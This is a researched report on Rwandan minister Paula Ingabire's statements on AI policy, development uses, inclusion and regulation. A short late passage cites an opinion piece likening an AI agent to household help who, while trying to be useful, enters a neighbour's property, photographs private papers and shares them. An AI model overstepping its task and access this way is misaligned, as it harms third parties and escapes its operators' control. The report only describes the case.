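# Paula Ingabire's public statements on AI governance, inclusion and risk

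## Who is Paula Ingabire, and where has she spoken about AI?

Paula Ingabire is a Rwandan computer engineer and politician who has served as her country's Minister of ICT (information and communications technology) and Innovation since October 2018. She appears as Paula Musoni on some official pages, such as the Embassy of Rwanda in Switzerland's *Rwanda Participates in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, WSIS Forum 2026* (2026), so finding all her remarks requires searching under both names. Her ministry helped write Rwanda's national policy on artificial intelligence (AI), and she often speaks for the government at meetings of ministers, companies and international bodies about the technology. She mostly discusses practical questions, including what AI could do for farmers and public offices in a poor country, who may be left out, what rules a small state should write, and how much say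 African governments should have in rules written elsewhere.

### Career and office

Ingabire earned her first degree in computer engineering in Kigali and later studied system design and management at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Before she joined the cabinet, she headed ICT at the Rwanda Development Board, the government's investment agency. According to the World Economic Forum's *Paula Ingabire*, a short official biography, she led the national programmes on e-government and cybersecurity there. She also coordinated Kigali Innovation City, a government project to build a technology hub for the continent, and the creation of Smart Africa, an initiative to use broadband to drive African growth. She came to AI from networks and public administration, and was interested in blockchain first. PC Tech Magazine described her as an advocate of blockchain, the shared-ledger technology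 behind cryptocurrencies, in *Paula Ingabire Retains Her Position as Rwanda's Minister of ICT and Innovation*.

Her other posts are mostly at the World Economic Forum, the Swiss-based organisation that runs the annual Davos meeting. She sits on its Board of Trustees and its cybersecurity board, and she was a founding board member of its EDISON Alliance, which works to bring people online. She also advises the Forum's network of Centres for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, which help governments write policy for new technologies. The network's first African centre opened in Kigali after a 2020 agreement between the Forum and her ministry, and it helped write Rwanda's AI policy. The Forum hosts many of her best-known appearances and publishes transcripts of them. When it praises Rwanda's AI policy, as in *Rwanda's AI strategy*, it is praising work it contributed to.

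Ingabire was still Rwanda's minister of ICT and innovation in December 2026, although one outlet had reported in September 2025 that she was being replaced. On 18 September 2025, President Paul Kagame made Yves Iradukunda, until then the ministry's permanent secretary (its senior official), a minister of state, a post below the full minister. allAfrica's *Kagame Names New State Minister, PSs and Key Officials in Presidency* (2025) noted that he was the first to hold that post at this ministry. On 22 September, Njoya's *Rwanda Names Tech Policy Veteran Yves Iradukunda as New Minister of ICT* (2025) reported that he was succeeding Ingabire, though it also gave his title as Minister of State. The similar titles probably caused the mix-up. The ministry's *About The Ministry* page lists Ingabire as minister and Iradukunda as minister of state, and the CIA's *Leaders and Cabinet Members* (2026),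 updated in June, also lists her as minister. On 2 December 2026, she met executives of the Chinese technology company Alibaba to discuss cloud computing and AI, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda, Chinese Tech Giant Explore Deeper Cooperation* (2026), which calls her Paula Musoni.

### The National AI Policy

Rwanda's cabinet approved the National AI Policy in April 2023, and Ingabire spoke at its launch that June. The policy is a government document, and its contents are not all her personal views. The Ministry of ICT and Innovation and the Rwanda Utilities Regulatory Authority (RURA) developed it, according to the ministry's public summary, *The National AI Policy* (2023). The Kigali centre, the German development agency GIZ and The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, supported them.

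The stated mission is to use AI for economic growth and a better quality of life, and to make Rwanda "a global innovator for responsible and inclusive AI". One of the five national objectives is for Rwanda to become "Africa's AI Lab". Rwanda was early in Africa, but Mauritius and Egypt already had national strategies, as CIO Africa pointed out at the time.

The policy has 14 recommendations in six priority areas. Three of the areas are "enablers", the things a country needs before it can do much with AI:

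- **Skills.** The plans run from teacher training and new school modules to apprenticeships, research degrees and a special visa for foreign specialists.
- **Infrastructure and compute**, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that AI systems depend on. The government wants cheaper cloud services for Rwandan firms and a study of whether Rwanda could host a data centre for the whole continent.
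- **Data.** Much of Rwanda's public data is still on paper or closed to outsiders, and a task force is to write rules for sharing it.

Two "accelerators" cover adoption in the public and private sectors. Plans for these areas include guidelines for buying AI systems, a fund to share the risk of government research projects, and five national AI projects with a high social or economic return. Ethics, the sixth area, is the only "safeguard".

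RURA wrote a separate set of guidelines for that sixth area. iAfrica lists five principles in the framework: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy (leaving people able to decide for themselves), justice (treating people fairly) and explicability (working in a way that somebody can explain). The first four are the standard principles of medical ethics. Victor Muvunyi, a technologist at the ministry, told The New Times, a Kigali newspaper, that a lending system may unfairly learn to favour applicants with steady jobs over those with irregular work. The guidelines do not appear to bind anyone. Under the plan, RURA is to promote them and revise them every three years, and success is measured by the number of companies and public bodies that use them.

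Most of the policy's funding was not in place at the start. The New Times reported in 2023 that the policy would need $76.5 million over five years, of which at least $1.2 million (under 2%) was already funded or budgeted. The same article cited a government estimate that AI could be worth $589 million to Rwanda over those years. The public summary contains no budget figures, so it doesn't show how the $76.5 million is divided among the six areas.

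There is no public evaluation of the policy's results yet. The policy assigns both coordination and monitoring to a Responsible AI Office inside the ministry, so the office would in effect assess its own work. The OECD's *The National AI Policy* (2025), an entry in an international database of AI policies, recorded in December 2025 that nobody had evaluated the policy, though an evaluation by the public administration was planned. In June 2026, the cabinet approved a separate National AI Agency.

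In a launch statement that the Forum and others printed, Ingabire said that Rwanda meant to be the first choice in Africa for anyone who wants to test or build "trustworthy AI technologies" suited to the continent. According to allAfrica, she promised that the government would "walk the talk" by using AI itself, and her two examples were weather warnings for farmers and better bus schedules in Kigali. She also said the plan would need "agile regulations", trained people, funding, research, accurate data and computing infrastructure. The press reported her priority sectors as agriculture, health, finance, education, manufacturing and public administration. The policy summary shares the first three but lists transport and trade instead of the rest.

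The press still repeats her remark at the launch that "70 per cent of the policy is focused on skills", as in Nkurunziza's (2026) *Rwanda's AI Ambition Takes Shape as Cabinet Approves New Agency*. A simple count from the public summary gives a lower share. Skills account for four of the 14 recommendations and for 21 of the 75 activities in the implementation plan, or 28%. Including about ten workshops and training courses listed elsewhere in the plan raises the share to roughly two-fifths. She may have meant 70% of the budget, which the summary does not break down, or she may have been speaking loosely. The figure is doubtful, but skills are the largest single area either way.

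### Where she has spoken

The table lists her main public statements on AI and related subjects since 2023, along with a few appearances for which there is little or no text.

| Date | Occasion | Form and record |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | *The Long Form*, a Rwandan podcast | Interview; audio without a transcript |
| June 2023 | Launch of the National AI Policy | Printed statement; press reports |
| 21 January 2025 | Davos, "Reinventing Digital Inclusion" | Panel; machine-made transcript and a press report |
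| 22 January 2025 | Davos, "AI: Lifting All Boats" | Panel; two transcripts |
| February 2025 | Paris, AI Action Summit | Remarks |
| April 2025 | Kigali, Global AI Summit on Africa | Remarks |
| 21 January 2026 | Davos, with Bill Gates and Peter Sands | Panel; captioned photograph |
| 20 February 2026 | New Delhi, AI Impact Summit | Remarks |
| 2026 | East African Community science conference | Remarks |
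| 16–17 June 2026 | MWC Kigali, a mobile-industry conference | Conference programme |
| July 2026 | Geneva, United Nations meetings on AI | Official notice of attendance |
| 1 September 2026 | Africa Food Systems Forum | Remarks |
| 21 October 2026 | Youth event with President Kagame, Kigali | Press report with quotations |

A few of these entries show only where she was or was due to be. Fairbanks's *Rwanda's next accomplishment* includes a photograph of her on a panel at Davos in 2026 with Gates and the head of the Global Fund, a health financing body, but the caption doesn't quote her. MWC Kigali's *Hon. Paula Ingabire* links her to a session on AI in financial technology, but it is a programme entry and doesn't record anything she said there.

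### How far to trust the record

Transcripts are the best written source for her views, and "AI: Lifting All Boats" has two, so they can be checked against each other. Digital Watch's *AI: Lifting All Boats* (2025), from a website that follows digital policy, is machine-generated and contains errors. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, appears as "Dr. Djurdjeva", and a warning "of weather and disaster" becomes one "of whether a disaster". At one point the transcript runs two speakers together, so that a comment by the moderator seems to come from the telecoms executive he was questioning. This last kind of error matters most for anyone quoting Ingabire, because it could attribute someone else's opinion to her.

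The World Economic Forum's *AI: Lifting All Boats* is cleaner than Digital Watch's text and better to quote, but it also has errors. Where Ingabire explains that poor countries should pool scarce resources, the Forum's text has "event data" and Digital Watch's has the more sensible "even data". When she later discusses a plan for East African countries to share electricity, they are "really working" on it in the Forum's text and "already working" on it in Digital Watch's. "Already working" is a much clearer claim of progress, but only the recording could settle which she said.

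Digital Watch's summaries, which appear above its transcripts, need even more caution. Both transcripts of that panel have Ingabire saying in her opening answer that networks cover about 93% of Rwanda's population and that 81% of households have electricity, but the summary gives 95% and 70%. The summary's figures may come from later in the session. For the other Davos panel, Digital Watch's *Reinventing Digital Inclusion / DAVOS 2025* (2025) introduces her as "Minister of Innovation, Technology and Innovation".

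The podcasts are available only as audio. Ntayombya interviewed her for *The Long Form* in *Artificial Intelligence, 5G and the tech funds that Rwanda is using*, and promised listeners a discussion of the risks as well as the benefits of Rwanda's technology plans. She also appeared on Tech Decoded's *Inside Rwanda's Digital Future with Minister Paula*, but her own ministry makes that series with GIZ, so it is unlikely to include hard questions. Recordings are the surest evidence of what somebody said, but they are slow to search, which may be why written accounts of her views draw so little on these long conversations.

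Most of the detailed newspaper coverage comes from Rwandan papers, especially The New Times, whose articles allAfrica republishes abroad. These articles are useful for dates and short quotations, but they need some checking. allAfrica (2025) dates Ingabire's remarks at Davos to "Tuesday, February 21", but the meeting took place in January. Nkurunziza's June 2026 article places the Kigali summit "earlier this year", although one of its captions correctly dates the summit to April 2025.

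Quotation marks do not always guarantee Ingabire's exact words either. In allAfrica's *Use Social Media to Build Skills, ICT Minister Tells Youth* (2026), one quoted passage begins "Digital tools could improve productivity", which reads more like a reporter's paraphrase than a speech to 10,000 young people in an arena. The article also reports only her views, as is common in coverage of official speeches, so such coverage can establish roughly what she said but offers little help in judging whether she was right.

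Ingabire seems to have published no opinion articles on AI. The only text under her byline is a printed speech, so nearly everything known about her views comes from prepared remarks or one- or two-minute answers on stage.

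## What does she think AI can do for development, and who might be left out?

Ingabire regards AI as one of several tools for improving public services, and she argues that a government should choose the problem before the tool. She explained this most fully at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, when the moderator, Rudra Chaudhuri, asked how useful AI projects could pay for themselves. According to the machine-made transcript in Digital Watch Observatory's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty* (2026), she replied that value "cannot just be seen in monetary terms" and that her government first asks what problem it wants to solve, then whether AI is the best solution or only part of one. Rwanda has been digitising its public services for more than 20 years, and she sees AI as a continuation of that work.

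She gave examples of how AI could help in schools, clinics and farms. It could help teachers mark tests and plan lessons, which would make the quality of teaching more even across the country. It could help community health workers diagnose illness, which would reduce hospital referrals and the cost of care per person. It could also give farmers better advice, which would raise their harvests and incomes. The financial benefits in health and farming would go to the health system and to farmers, who may not be the ones paying to run the software, so Chaudhuri's question about running costs remains open. For now, donors provide some of the money. The New Times' *Key projects as Rwanda's AI hub funding rises to Rwf25bn* (2025) reported that the Gates Foundation had committed $17.5 million to a hub for AI projects in health, education and agriculture, including a tool that marks photographs of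 primary-school tests.

It is harder to tell how strictly she applies the question of whether AI is the best tool. In an interview three months before New Delhi, she described Rwanda's approach to technology in general, telling Benamara (2025), in *Rwanda's Digital Blueprint*, that the country asks whether technology could meet a need, "and the answer is always yes". She also said that technology should not exist for its own sake, so she may only have meant that Rwanda is willing to try things. But if the answer is always yes, the question doesn't rule out any project, and she did not name a problem in either conversation for which her ministry had considered AI and chosen something simpler.

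### Farm advice as the main example

Ingabire (2026) applied this reasoning to agriculture in *Here Is Our AI Plan to Reach 2.5 Million Rwandan Farmers*, a speech to potential funders in Kigali on 1 September 2026. She said that nearly half of the jobs in sub-Saharan Africa are in agriculture, yet millions of farmers decide what to plant, how much fertiliser to use and where to sell with too little information, or information that comes too late.

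Ingabire argued that AI can now draw more value from the growing digital record of Rwandan farming that earlier digital services have created. "We did not start with AI," she said. Almost a decade ago the government launched e-Soko, which put prices from more than 30 markets on farmers' phones. Then came Smart Nkunganire, a platform for subsidised seed and fertiliser. More than 1.5 million farmers have registered on it, and they order through USSD, the text menus that work on any mobile phone without an internet connection.

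Her main example of AI in use is Tunga, a voice assistant that the agriculture ministry is testing through its call centre. A farmer asks a question in Kinyarwanda, and Tunga looks for the answer in advice that the ministry, the national agriculture board and their partners have checked. It passes unclear questions to a human expert. In the test phase, it answered 60% of questions correctly. As she described it, Tunga relies on this advice and not on the price and subsidy records, so it is weak evidence for her point about foundations. Those records would probably matter more for lending or planning subsidies.

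The government wants agricultural extension (advice and training for farmers) to cover 69% of farmers in 2029, up from 35% in 2023. Ingabire put the goal at more than 2.5 million farmers. If that is 69% of the total, extension covered roughly 1.3 million in 2023 and must cover another 1.2 million by 2029. She promised to keep hiring advisers but said that hiring alone would not close the gap. She didn't explain what counts as coverage. If one call to Tunga counts the same as regular visits from an adviser, the government could meet the target even if many farmers get no help beyond that call.

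Advice to farmers is the first of her four priorities for AI in agriculture. The others are to detect pests and diseases earlier, to connect farmers with buyers, credit and insurance, and to help the government forecast production and direct its subsidies. She then asked the funders for five things:

1. Reliable local data on soil, weather, crops, livestock and markets, in systems that can exchange it, with rules for its use.
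2. Language datasets, farming knowledge and models suited to Africa, some of them free for anyone to build on.
3. Services for "the last mile" that work by voice, on basic phones, through advisers and, where possible, offline.
4. Patient funding over several years, to take services that work for 10,000 farmers to millions. She said this might be her most important request.
5. Training, so that African governments and research institutes can maintain and evaluate the systems themselves.

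The third request is in some tension with her praise for PlantVillage Nuru, an app used in Kenya that identifies cassava disease from a photograph of a leaf. She cited research in which the app did better than farmers and extension agents. But Nuru needs a smartphone, which many of the farmers she wants to reach do not have. An adviser with a smartphone could use it on their behalf, which would fit her wider plan better than expecting each farmer to buy one.

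### What a 60% score means

Out of 1,000 questions, a system with Tunga's score would answer 600 correctly. Ingabire did not say what happens to the other 400, which matters more for safety than the score. If Tunga passed all 400 to the call centre, staff would have to answer them, but no farmer would get a wrong answer from the machine. If it passed on only 200, farmers would get wrong advice on the other 200. If each of the 2.5 million farmers she wants to reach asked one question, a million questions would need a person or get a wrong answer.

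Passing on unclear questions is a sensible safeguard, but it only catches errors the system can recognise, and a clear question can still get a wrong answer. Some mistakes also do much more harm than others. A farmer who hears the wrong market day loses a morning, while one who hears the wrong pesticide dose may lose the crop. Ingabire did not give the number of test questions, explain who marked the answers, or say how often the call centre's own staff are right. A comparison with the staff could help Tunga's case. In 2023 nearly two-thirds of farmers had no extension service, and for them the alternative to an imperfect assistant may be a neighbour's guess.

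Nobody seems to have published an evaluation of Tunga. CGIAR, an international network of agricultural research centres, argues in *Beyond the model* that accuracy is only a fraction of what makes farm advice succeed. A farmer also has to understand the advice, trust it and be able to afford to follow it, so even a full set of test scores would not show whether Tunga helps. Comparable projects have begun to ask farmers directly. *Disrupting agricultural advisory utilizing generative AI* (2025), from the Gates Foundation, GIZ and CLEAR Global, describes pilots in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar for farmers with little reading or digital skill, and draws on more than 800 farmer surveys. Some of those services, like Tunga, look up curated advice before answering.

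Rwandan officials expect much from AI in farming. Umunota's *AI expected to contribute 6% to Rwanda's GDP by 2030* (2026) reported projections that by 2030 AI will raise agricultural productivity by up to 25%, cut water and fertiliser use by around 20% and increase farmers' incomes by about half. These are large effects to expect within four years from services that are partly still in testing. Ingabire has been more careful about evidence. In September she asked the funders to help "rigorously measure" whether the technology raises productivity. In New Delhi she said she wanted the next AI summit to quantify AI's impact and to hear from communities it had harmed as well as those it had helped.

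### Could basic uses add 6% to GDP?

Her largest claim for AI, made at Davos in January 2025, is that even basic uses could contribute at least 6% of Rwanda's GDP. She mentioned early warnings for farmers, tax collection and social security claims. According to The New Times, the figure comes from a study by the consulting firm McKinsey and her own ministry, and it is the government's five-year estimate of $589 million expressed as a share of GDP. That would be a return of nearly eight dollars for each dollar the National AI Policy costs. The ministry does not appear to have published the study, so outsiders can't check which uses it counted, how quickly it assumed people would adopt them, or whether it subtracted lost jobs.

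The claim has also changed as people have repeated it. Ingabire's "at least" made 6% a minimum. CNBC Africa's *WEF 2025* (2025) reported that the gain could come by 2025, which must be a slip, as the year had barely begun. By February 2026, the International Science Council's *Rwanda AI* (2026) was calling it a national target of "up to 6 percent". In June 2026 the ministry's permanent secretary told politicians that AI could add up to 6% by 2030, and according to Umunota he still valued this at $589 million.

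The figures of $589 million and 6% of GDP are no longer consistent. Together they imply an economy of about $9.8 billion, and Rwanda's was already larger than that when the cabinet approved the policy. In an economy of $20 billion, $589 million would be just under 3% of GDP.

In the World Economic Forum's transcript, Ingabire presents her 6% figure as a response to Kristalina Georgieva of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), who had just told the panel that AI could lift global growth by 0.8%. Georgieva was talking about the world economy's annual growth rate and Ingabire about a total for Rwanda, so comparing the figures directly could wrongly suggest that Rwanda expects to gain seven or eight times as much as the world. An economy that grows 0.8 percentage points faster each year would be 6% larger after about 7.3 years than it would otherwise have been (1.008^7.3 ≈ 1.06).

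The press accounts allow two readings of Rwanda's $589 million gain. If the gain built up to 6% of GDP over the study's five years, it would add about 1.2 percentage points to growth each year, one and a half times the IMF's figure. If $589 million is the sum of all the gains over those five years, the average is only $118 million a year, and the lasting effect on GDP would be far below 6%.

Georgieva's other figures are a reason to expect smaller gains in poor countries. She said AI would affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies but only 26% in low-income ones, and that the two groups differed by about 50% in their ability to turn AI into growth. Rwanda could still do better than most low-income countries, especially if tax and benefits offices can save money quickly. Without the study, though, the 6% figure is best read as the government's hope rather than a tested forecast.

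### Who might be left out

Ingabire does not assume that these gains will reach everyone. On the other Davos panel, a day earlier, she warned that "if we're not careful, AI will exacerbate the digital divide" (Digital Watch Observatory, *Reinventing Digital Inclusion*, 2025), and allAfrica (2025) reported nearly the same words. People who already have phones, skills and a connection can use AI to get better advice and services, so those without them may fall further behind even if their own lives get no worse.

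In January 2025 she put network coverage at 93% and the share of households with electricity at 81%, which means roughly a million of Rwanda's 14 million people had no network and nearly one household in five had no power. She considers the usage gap a larger problem than coverage. This gap consists of people who live within reach of a network but do not use the internet. She blames a lack of digital skills, the price of devices and the cost of going online, and in her interview with Benamara she added a shortage of content in local languages. She gave no figure for this gap in Rwanda.

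More recent descriptions are less precise. In April 2026, the United Nations Development Programme's *Assessment of Rwanda's Potential in AI and Innovation* described the country as having "robust connectivity". In her September speech, Ingabire gave no new percentages but told the funders that fewer farmers were connected than she would like. Both can be right, because a country can have good networks that many of its people don't use.

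On a Davos panel titled "AI: Lifting All Boats", Georgieva raised a more basic objection, that rising water does not help people who have no boat. She said the discussion was "a bit theoretical" for a large part of the population in developing countries. When the moderator suggested that a village with one smartphone could still receive storm warnings, she agreed that people can benefit from AI with only a phone. But she thought making AI an integral part of economic growth was much harder, because producing data and running the systems takes far more energy and equipment.

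Ingabire spoke next but did not directly answer the point about boats. She gave her 6% estimate, acknowledged the usage gap and the need for more electricity, and asked how Rwanda could avoid lagging too far behind. She came closer to a reply later in the session, when she said that Rwanda did not invent drones but used them early to deliver medical products to rural areas, and that other countries have since studied its drone rules. The example is better than she made it sound, because a patient who receives blood or medicine by drone needs no phone, skills or electricity at home. A health worker or farm adviser with an AI tool could help people in the same way. This would not address Georgieva's point about growth, but it partly answers her worry about people who have no means of their own to use AI.

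Most of Ingabire's remedies aim to give people those means. She wants to provide devices and digital training together, since people need a device to learn on. She has discussed a "vaccine model" with organisations such as UNICEF, in which several countries would pool their orders, negotiate a lower price with manufacturers and help buyers pay in stages. But even at $100 each, devices for Rwanda's roughly three million students would cost about $300 million, around four times the budget of the National AI Policy.

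She has reported more progress on language than on any other remedy. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, she said that private firms, mostly startups, had raised the accuracy of a Kinyarwanda language model from about 16% to about 86% in eight months, according to The New Times (2025). The report has no details of the test, so the 86% can't be compared with Tunga's 60%. A voice assistant can fail either at recognising the words or at finding the right advice. Still, such a rapid improvement suggests that Tunga's score may soon rise above 60%. In September, she said more bluntly that a model that can't speak farmers' language "will never transform agriculture".

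She has said less about women. The show notes for Embedded's April 2025 podcast interview, *Inside Rwanda's AI Blueprint*, list among its themes that women should lead the design of AI systems and not only use them, but this is the producers' summary, not a quotation. According to the notes for another episode of the same podcast, women worldwide are 25% less likely than men to use AI tools, and the investor Fatoumata Ba told Ingabire's Davos panel that roughly half of women in Africa lack broadband. Rwanda's planned AI advice service for small farmers is meant particularly for women and young people, and will work by text message, voice and WhatsApp. Ingabire has set no public target for women's involvement in designing it.

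### Skills and jobs

Ingabire accepts that AI will eliminate some jobs, but she expects new ones of "even higher economic value" to appear. "These disruptions are bound to happen," she told The New Times after the policy's launch, and she argued that Rwanda should change its education system instead of rejecting the technology out of fear. In Paris she said talent made up "maybe 60 per cent" of the policy's focus, a lower figure than the 70% she had given for skills at the launch.

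Her account of jobs does not address timing. New jobs may come years after the old ones have gone, and they may require different skills or appear in different places. Robert F. Smith, an American software investor, was more pessimistic on the Davos inclusion panel shortly before Ingabire arrived. He put the world's knowledge workers at about a billion and said that AI would help some of them but leave others with "no reason for them to exist". The risk may be lower for Rwandan farmers than for office workers, and Ingabire said in her September speech that AI was not meant to replace farmers or agronomists. But young Rwandans who train for office or software work, as her policy encourages, are preparing for some of the jobs that Smith considered most exposed.

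At a public event with President Kagame in Kigali in October 2026, allAfrica reported, Ingabire urged young people to make learning a daily habit and to use the internet to gain skills that would stay useful as technology changed their professions. She said they did not need to return to formal education, and that technology could help a tailor or a farmer as well as a programmer. She also warned that employers increasingly look at how candidates behave online, and that comparing oneself with other people's successes on social media can harm mental health and tempt people into shortcuts.

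This advice is reasonable for someone with a smartphone and money for data, but a young person in the usage gap can't follow it until they have the cheaper devices, affordable internet and local-language material she has called for elsewhere. A year earlier, she had described the same problem as one for governments, telling Benamara that without the right skills "we risk creating a generation disconnected" from the opportunities around it.

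## How does she want AI regulated, and which risks does she name?

Ingabire wants Rwanda to write rules for one use of AI at a time, as the government gains experience with each, instead of passing a general law in advance. She set out this approach, adaptive regulation, across three public statements over 13 months. The statements are consistent, but the last goes further than the first.

At Davos in January 2025, she argued that governments should use AI as well as regulate it. "We can't only put on a hat of regulations and policymaking," she told a panel on digital inclusion, according to allAfrica. She said ministries that used AI in their own services would understand what they were regulating and could write rules that helped private firms innovate.

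At the Kigali summit that April, she argued that a country can both promote and oversee AI, saying, "For us, these two things coexist" (Tih, 2025, *Africa's Innovation Potential Takes Center Stage at Kigali AI Summit*). As evidence, she cited the National AI Policy and its ethical guidelines, which appear to be voluntary.

She explained the approach most fully in New Delhi in February 2026. According to Digital Watch's transcript of the panel, she said Rwanda would rather find where AI brings the largest benefits and then "build regulations according to the use cases that we're implementing" than start with "a very abstract regulatory framework", which might not address the real risks. At Davos she had presented experiments as a way to prepare for regulation, and in New Delhi she also used them as a reason not to begin with general rules.

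Moses Mugisha, president of the Rwanda Law Student Forum, defends putting learning first in allAfrica's *Rwanda's Skills-First Path to Ai Governance* (2026). He argues that a regulator who cannot interpret a risk assessment cannot judge whether a company has met a standard. The same applies to legislators. Ingabire called the AI training that members of Rwanda's parliament received an important first step towards effective AI governance, according to Cenfri's *Members of Rwandan Parliament receive training on AI*.

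Two of her fellow panellists in New Delhi supported parts of her case. Terah Lyons, who heads AI and data policy at JPMorgan Chase, said that judging risk use by use keeps the discussion practical. Her bank has used AI in this way for more than ten years. But banks already have experienced supervisors and large compliance departments, which a new health or farming service in Rwanda may lack. Lyons also wanted rules to be consistent across borders, because her bank operates in over 100 countries. If every country wrote its own rules for every use, a company like hers would face thousands.

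John Palfrey, president of the MacArthur Foundation, an American philanthropy, called the choice between regulation and innovation a "false binary" and said that regulation sometimes prompts innovation. This fits Ingabire's remark in Kigali. His point also weakens the usual argument for delaying rules, that they would slow companies down. But Palfrey wanted a "stable regulatory regime", and adaptive rules may be less stable, since a startup that designs a product around this year's rules may have to change it next year.

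### What it would mean for a diagnostic aid

The diagnostic software she wants for community health workers shows how this could work. She said in New Delhi that the government tries to understand, for each use, which risks are unique to it and how to address them. She did not set out a procedure, but her description suggests roughly this sequence:

1. The health ministry defines the problem, such as health workers sending too many patients to hospital or missing serious illness.
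2. Officials list what could go wrong with this tool in these clinics.
3. A few clinics test it, with a clinician checking its advice.
4. The government writes rules from the results, covering who may use the tool, when a worker must ignore it and refer the patient, and who answers for mistakes.
5. Officials revise the rules as the tool or the evidence changes.

A made-up example shows why rules for a particular use can be better than general ones. Suppose health workers see 1,000 patients, 50 of whom need a hospital. Tool A refers 200 patients, including 48 of the 50. Tool B refers 100, including 40 of the 50. Tool B is right for 930 patients and Tool A for 846, so a general rule requiring 90% accuracy would allow B and ban A. Yet B misses ten people who need a hospital, while A misses two. A rule for diagnostic aids could limit missed cases directly. This matters for Ingabire's plans because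 one of the benefits she expects from such tools is fewer referrals, which a tool can easily achieve by missing more illness.

Local testing would also find problems that a developer abroad might not expect. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) warn in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* that models trained mainly on European and American data may be less reliable in African clinics, and that power cuts could interrupt a diagnosis. A general law could require "reliability", but somebody would still have to decide what a health worker should do when the power fails.

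The weakness of writing rules after gaining experience is that the first patients face the risks with the least protection. A small trial with a clinician checking every answer would reduce that danger, but only if the trial has rules from the start. In New Delhi, Ingabire named no AI rule that Rwanda had already written this way. Her best precedent is still the country's drone regulation.

Adaptive regulation could also miss uses that the government did not choose. Ingabire spoke of rules for use cases "we're implementing", but many AI systems will reach Rwanda through private buyers. Mugisha cites imported cars with self-driving features that are not certified for local use. If a driver switched on these features and hit somebody, he writes, it would be unclear under Rwandan law who was responsible. Ingabire's method could cover such cars because it isn't limited to public projects, but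 officials would have to look for risky uses as well as promising ones.

Mugisha proposes a separate AI Act with binding duties for high-risk systems and robots. His model is Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires continuous risk management. Article 9 applies to providers, though Mugisha says it also places equivalent duties on organisations that deploy a system. Deployers have lighter duties under another article. His proposal and Ingabire's could be combined. A short general law could require a risk assessment, a named responsible person and a way to complain for every high-risk use, while separate rules set the limits for each use.

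### What the data protection law covers

Rwanda has one general law that applies to many AI systems, its data protection and privacy law. Ingabire said in New Delhi that it governs how organisations "collect, use, and process data", and she called it the foundation for the country's control over its data. She mentioned the law again when describing Rwandans' worries about AI, since many of the planned services will use personal information.

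The law, passed in October 2021, treats health records as sensitive data and requires organisations that handle personal data to register. It also gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated processing, with some exceptions. For a diagnostic aid, the law would govern what patient information the clinic may collect, where the clinic may store it and whether the developer may reuse it.

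But the law protects a patient's information much better than it protects the patient from a wrong diagnosis. A tool could handle every record lawfully and still miss malaria. The right concerning automated decisions may not help either, because a health worker who decides after reading the software's advice is part of the decision, even if she always follows that advice. Rules for the particular use would have to provide most of the protection against wrong diagnoses.

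UNDP describes Rwanda's Data Protection Office as a guardian of data ethics and trust. The office is part of the National Cyber Security Authority, a state body, so its independence matters most when another part of the state misuses data.

### The risks she names

In Kigali, Ingabire named bias and discrimination as risks of AI. In New Delhi, she added the misuse of personal data and harms "unique to that particular application". She has also warned about the digital divide and dependence on foreign systems. Nkurunziza reports in *Africa Must Build Its Own AI, Says Rwanda’s ICT Minister* that she told an East African science conference this dependence was "the greatest risk".

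All of these risks are plausible, and some could harm Rwandans soon. They mostly concern a system that works badly, treats people unfairly or reaches the wrong hands. She has said much less about the harm a very capable system could do by helping a malicious user or by pursuing a task in ways its operators did not intend. Both are central concerns of AI safety in the narrower sense, which deals with severe harm from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

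Her New Delhi remarks do not mention loss of control, catastrophic misuse or AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), and neither do any known remarks from her other appearances. Her remarks at the Paris summit a year earlier, as reported in The New Times' *ICT minister on how Rwanda uses AI in healthcare, agriculture* (2025), were about uses, data and talent. Much of the record is short answers or untranscribed audio, so these omissions are weak evidence of her private view.

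The subject has reached Rwanda's press. In October 2026, Carl Mabuka's opinion article, allAfrica's *Who Has Ultimate Control of the Ai Tools We Are Using* (2026), compared an AI agent to new household help who, trying to be useful, finds the key to a neighbour's gate, photographs his private papers and shares them with the whole estate. OpenAI's account of tests of its own agents prompted the article. A rule for one use of AI would have trouble with such a case, because the agent leaves the task the rule was written for.

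### Bletchley and the turn towards impact

Rwanda officially accepted that frontier AI may be dangerous when it backed the Bletchley Declaration. Ingabire attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, and appears in a photograph of the meeting in Condia's *Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda to ensure AI safety with ‘The Bletchley Declaration’*. Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda were the only African countries among the 28 that backed the declaration, along with the European Union.

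*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. It names misuse and problems of control, and expresses particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The participating governments resolved to identify shared risks, build scientific understanding of them, develop risk-based policies at home and support an international network of safety research. They also said companies developing frontier AI have a particularly strong responsibility to test it.

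The declaration's commitments are broad. It sets no deadlines or penalties and does not require countries to pass a law or open a safety institute. It allows for different national approaches and calls for governments to consider "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation, so Ingabire's method is compatible with it. However, a government's support for a joint text is not her own argument. The only words of hers that Condia quotes come from the launch of Rwanda's AI policy and do not mention the declaration.

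In New Delhi, the moderator, Rudra Chaudhuri, recalled that the Bletchley summit had been about risk and early warning, and asked Ingabire whether a global agreement was possible. She said it was, and spoke of shared standards, but did not discuss early warning or safety institutes. At the end of the session she said it was "great" that the summits had begun with safety and governance and had now moved to impact and implementation.

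Some analysts regret the change she welcomed. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence and security institute RUSI, argues that the 2025 summit turned to "boosterism" while the risks of very capable AI remained. Another RUSI article, *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, provides the best reply, noting that the earlier summits combined a tight focus on safety with limited participation. Three African countries were at Bletchley, so Ingabire has good reason to prefer larger meetings about problems her voters recognise. Those meetings can still discuss safety, and they could begin with the people harmed by AI whom she asked to hear from in New Delhi.

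### Dangers in the model underneath

A serious difficulty with regulating AI by use case is that many uses may rely on the same general-purpose model. The Government of Rwanda has a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic, an American developer of such models, that covers health, education and the public sector. A flaw in one model could appear in clinics, classrooms and government offices at once. Regulators who review each use separately might treat it as a small local fault or miss it altogether.

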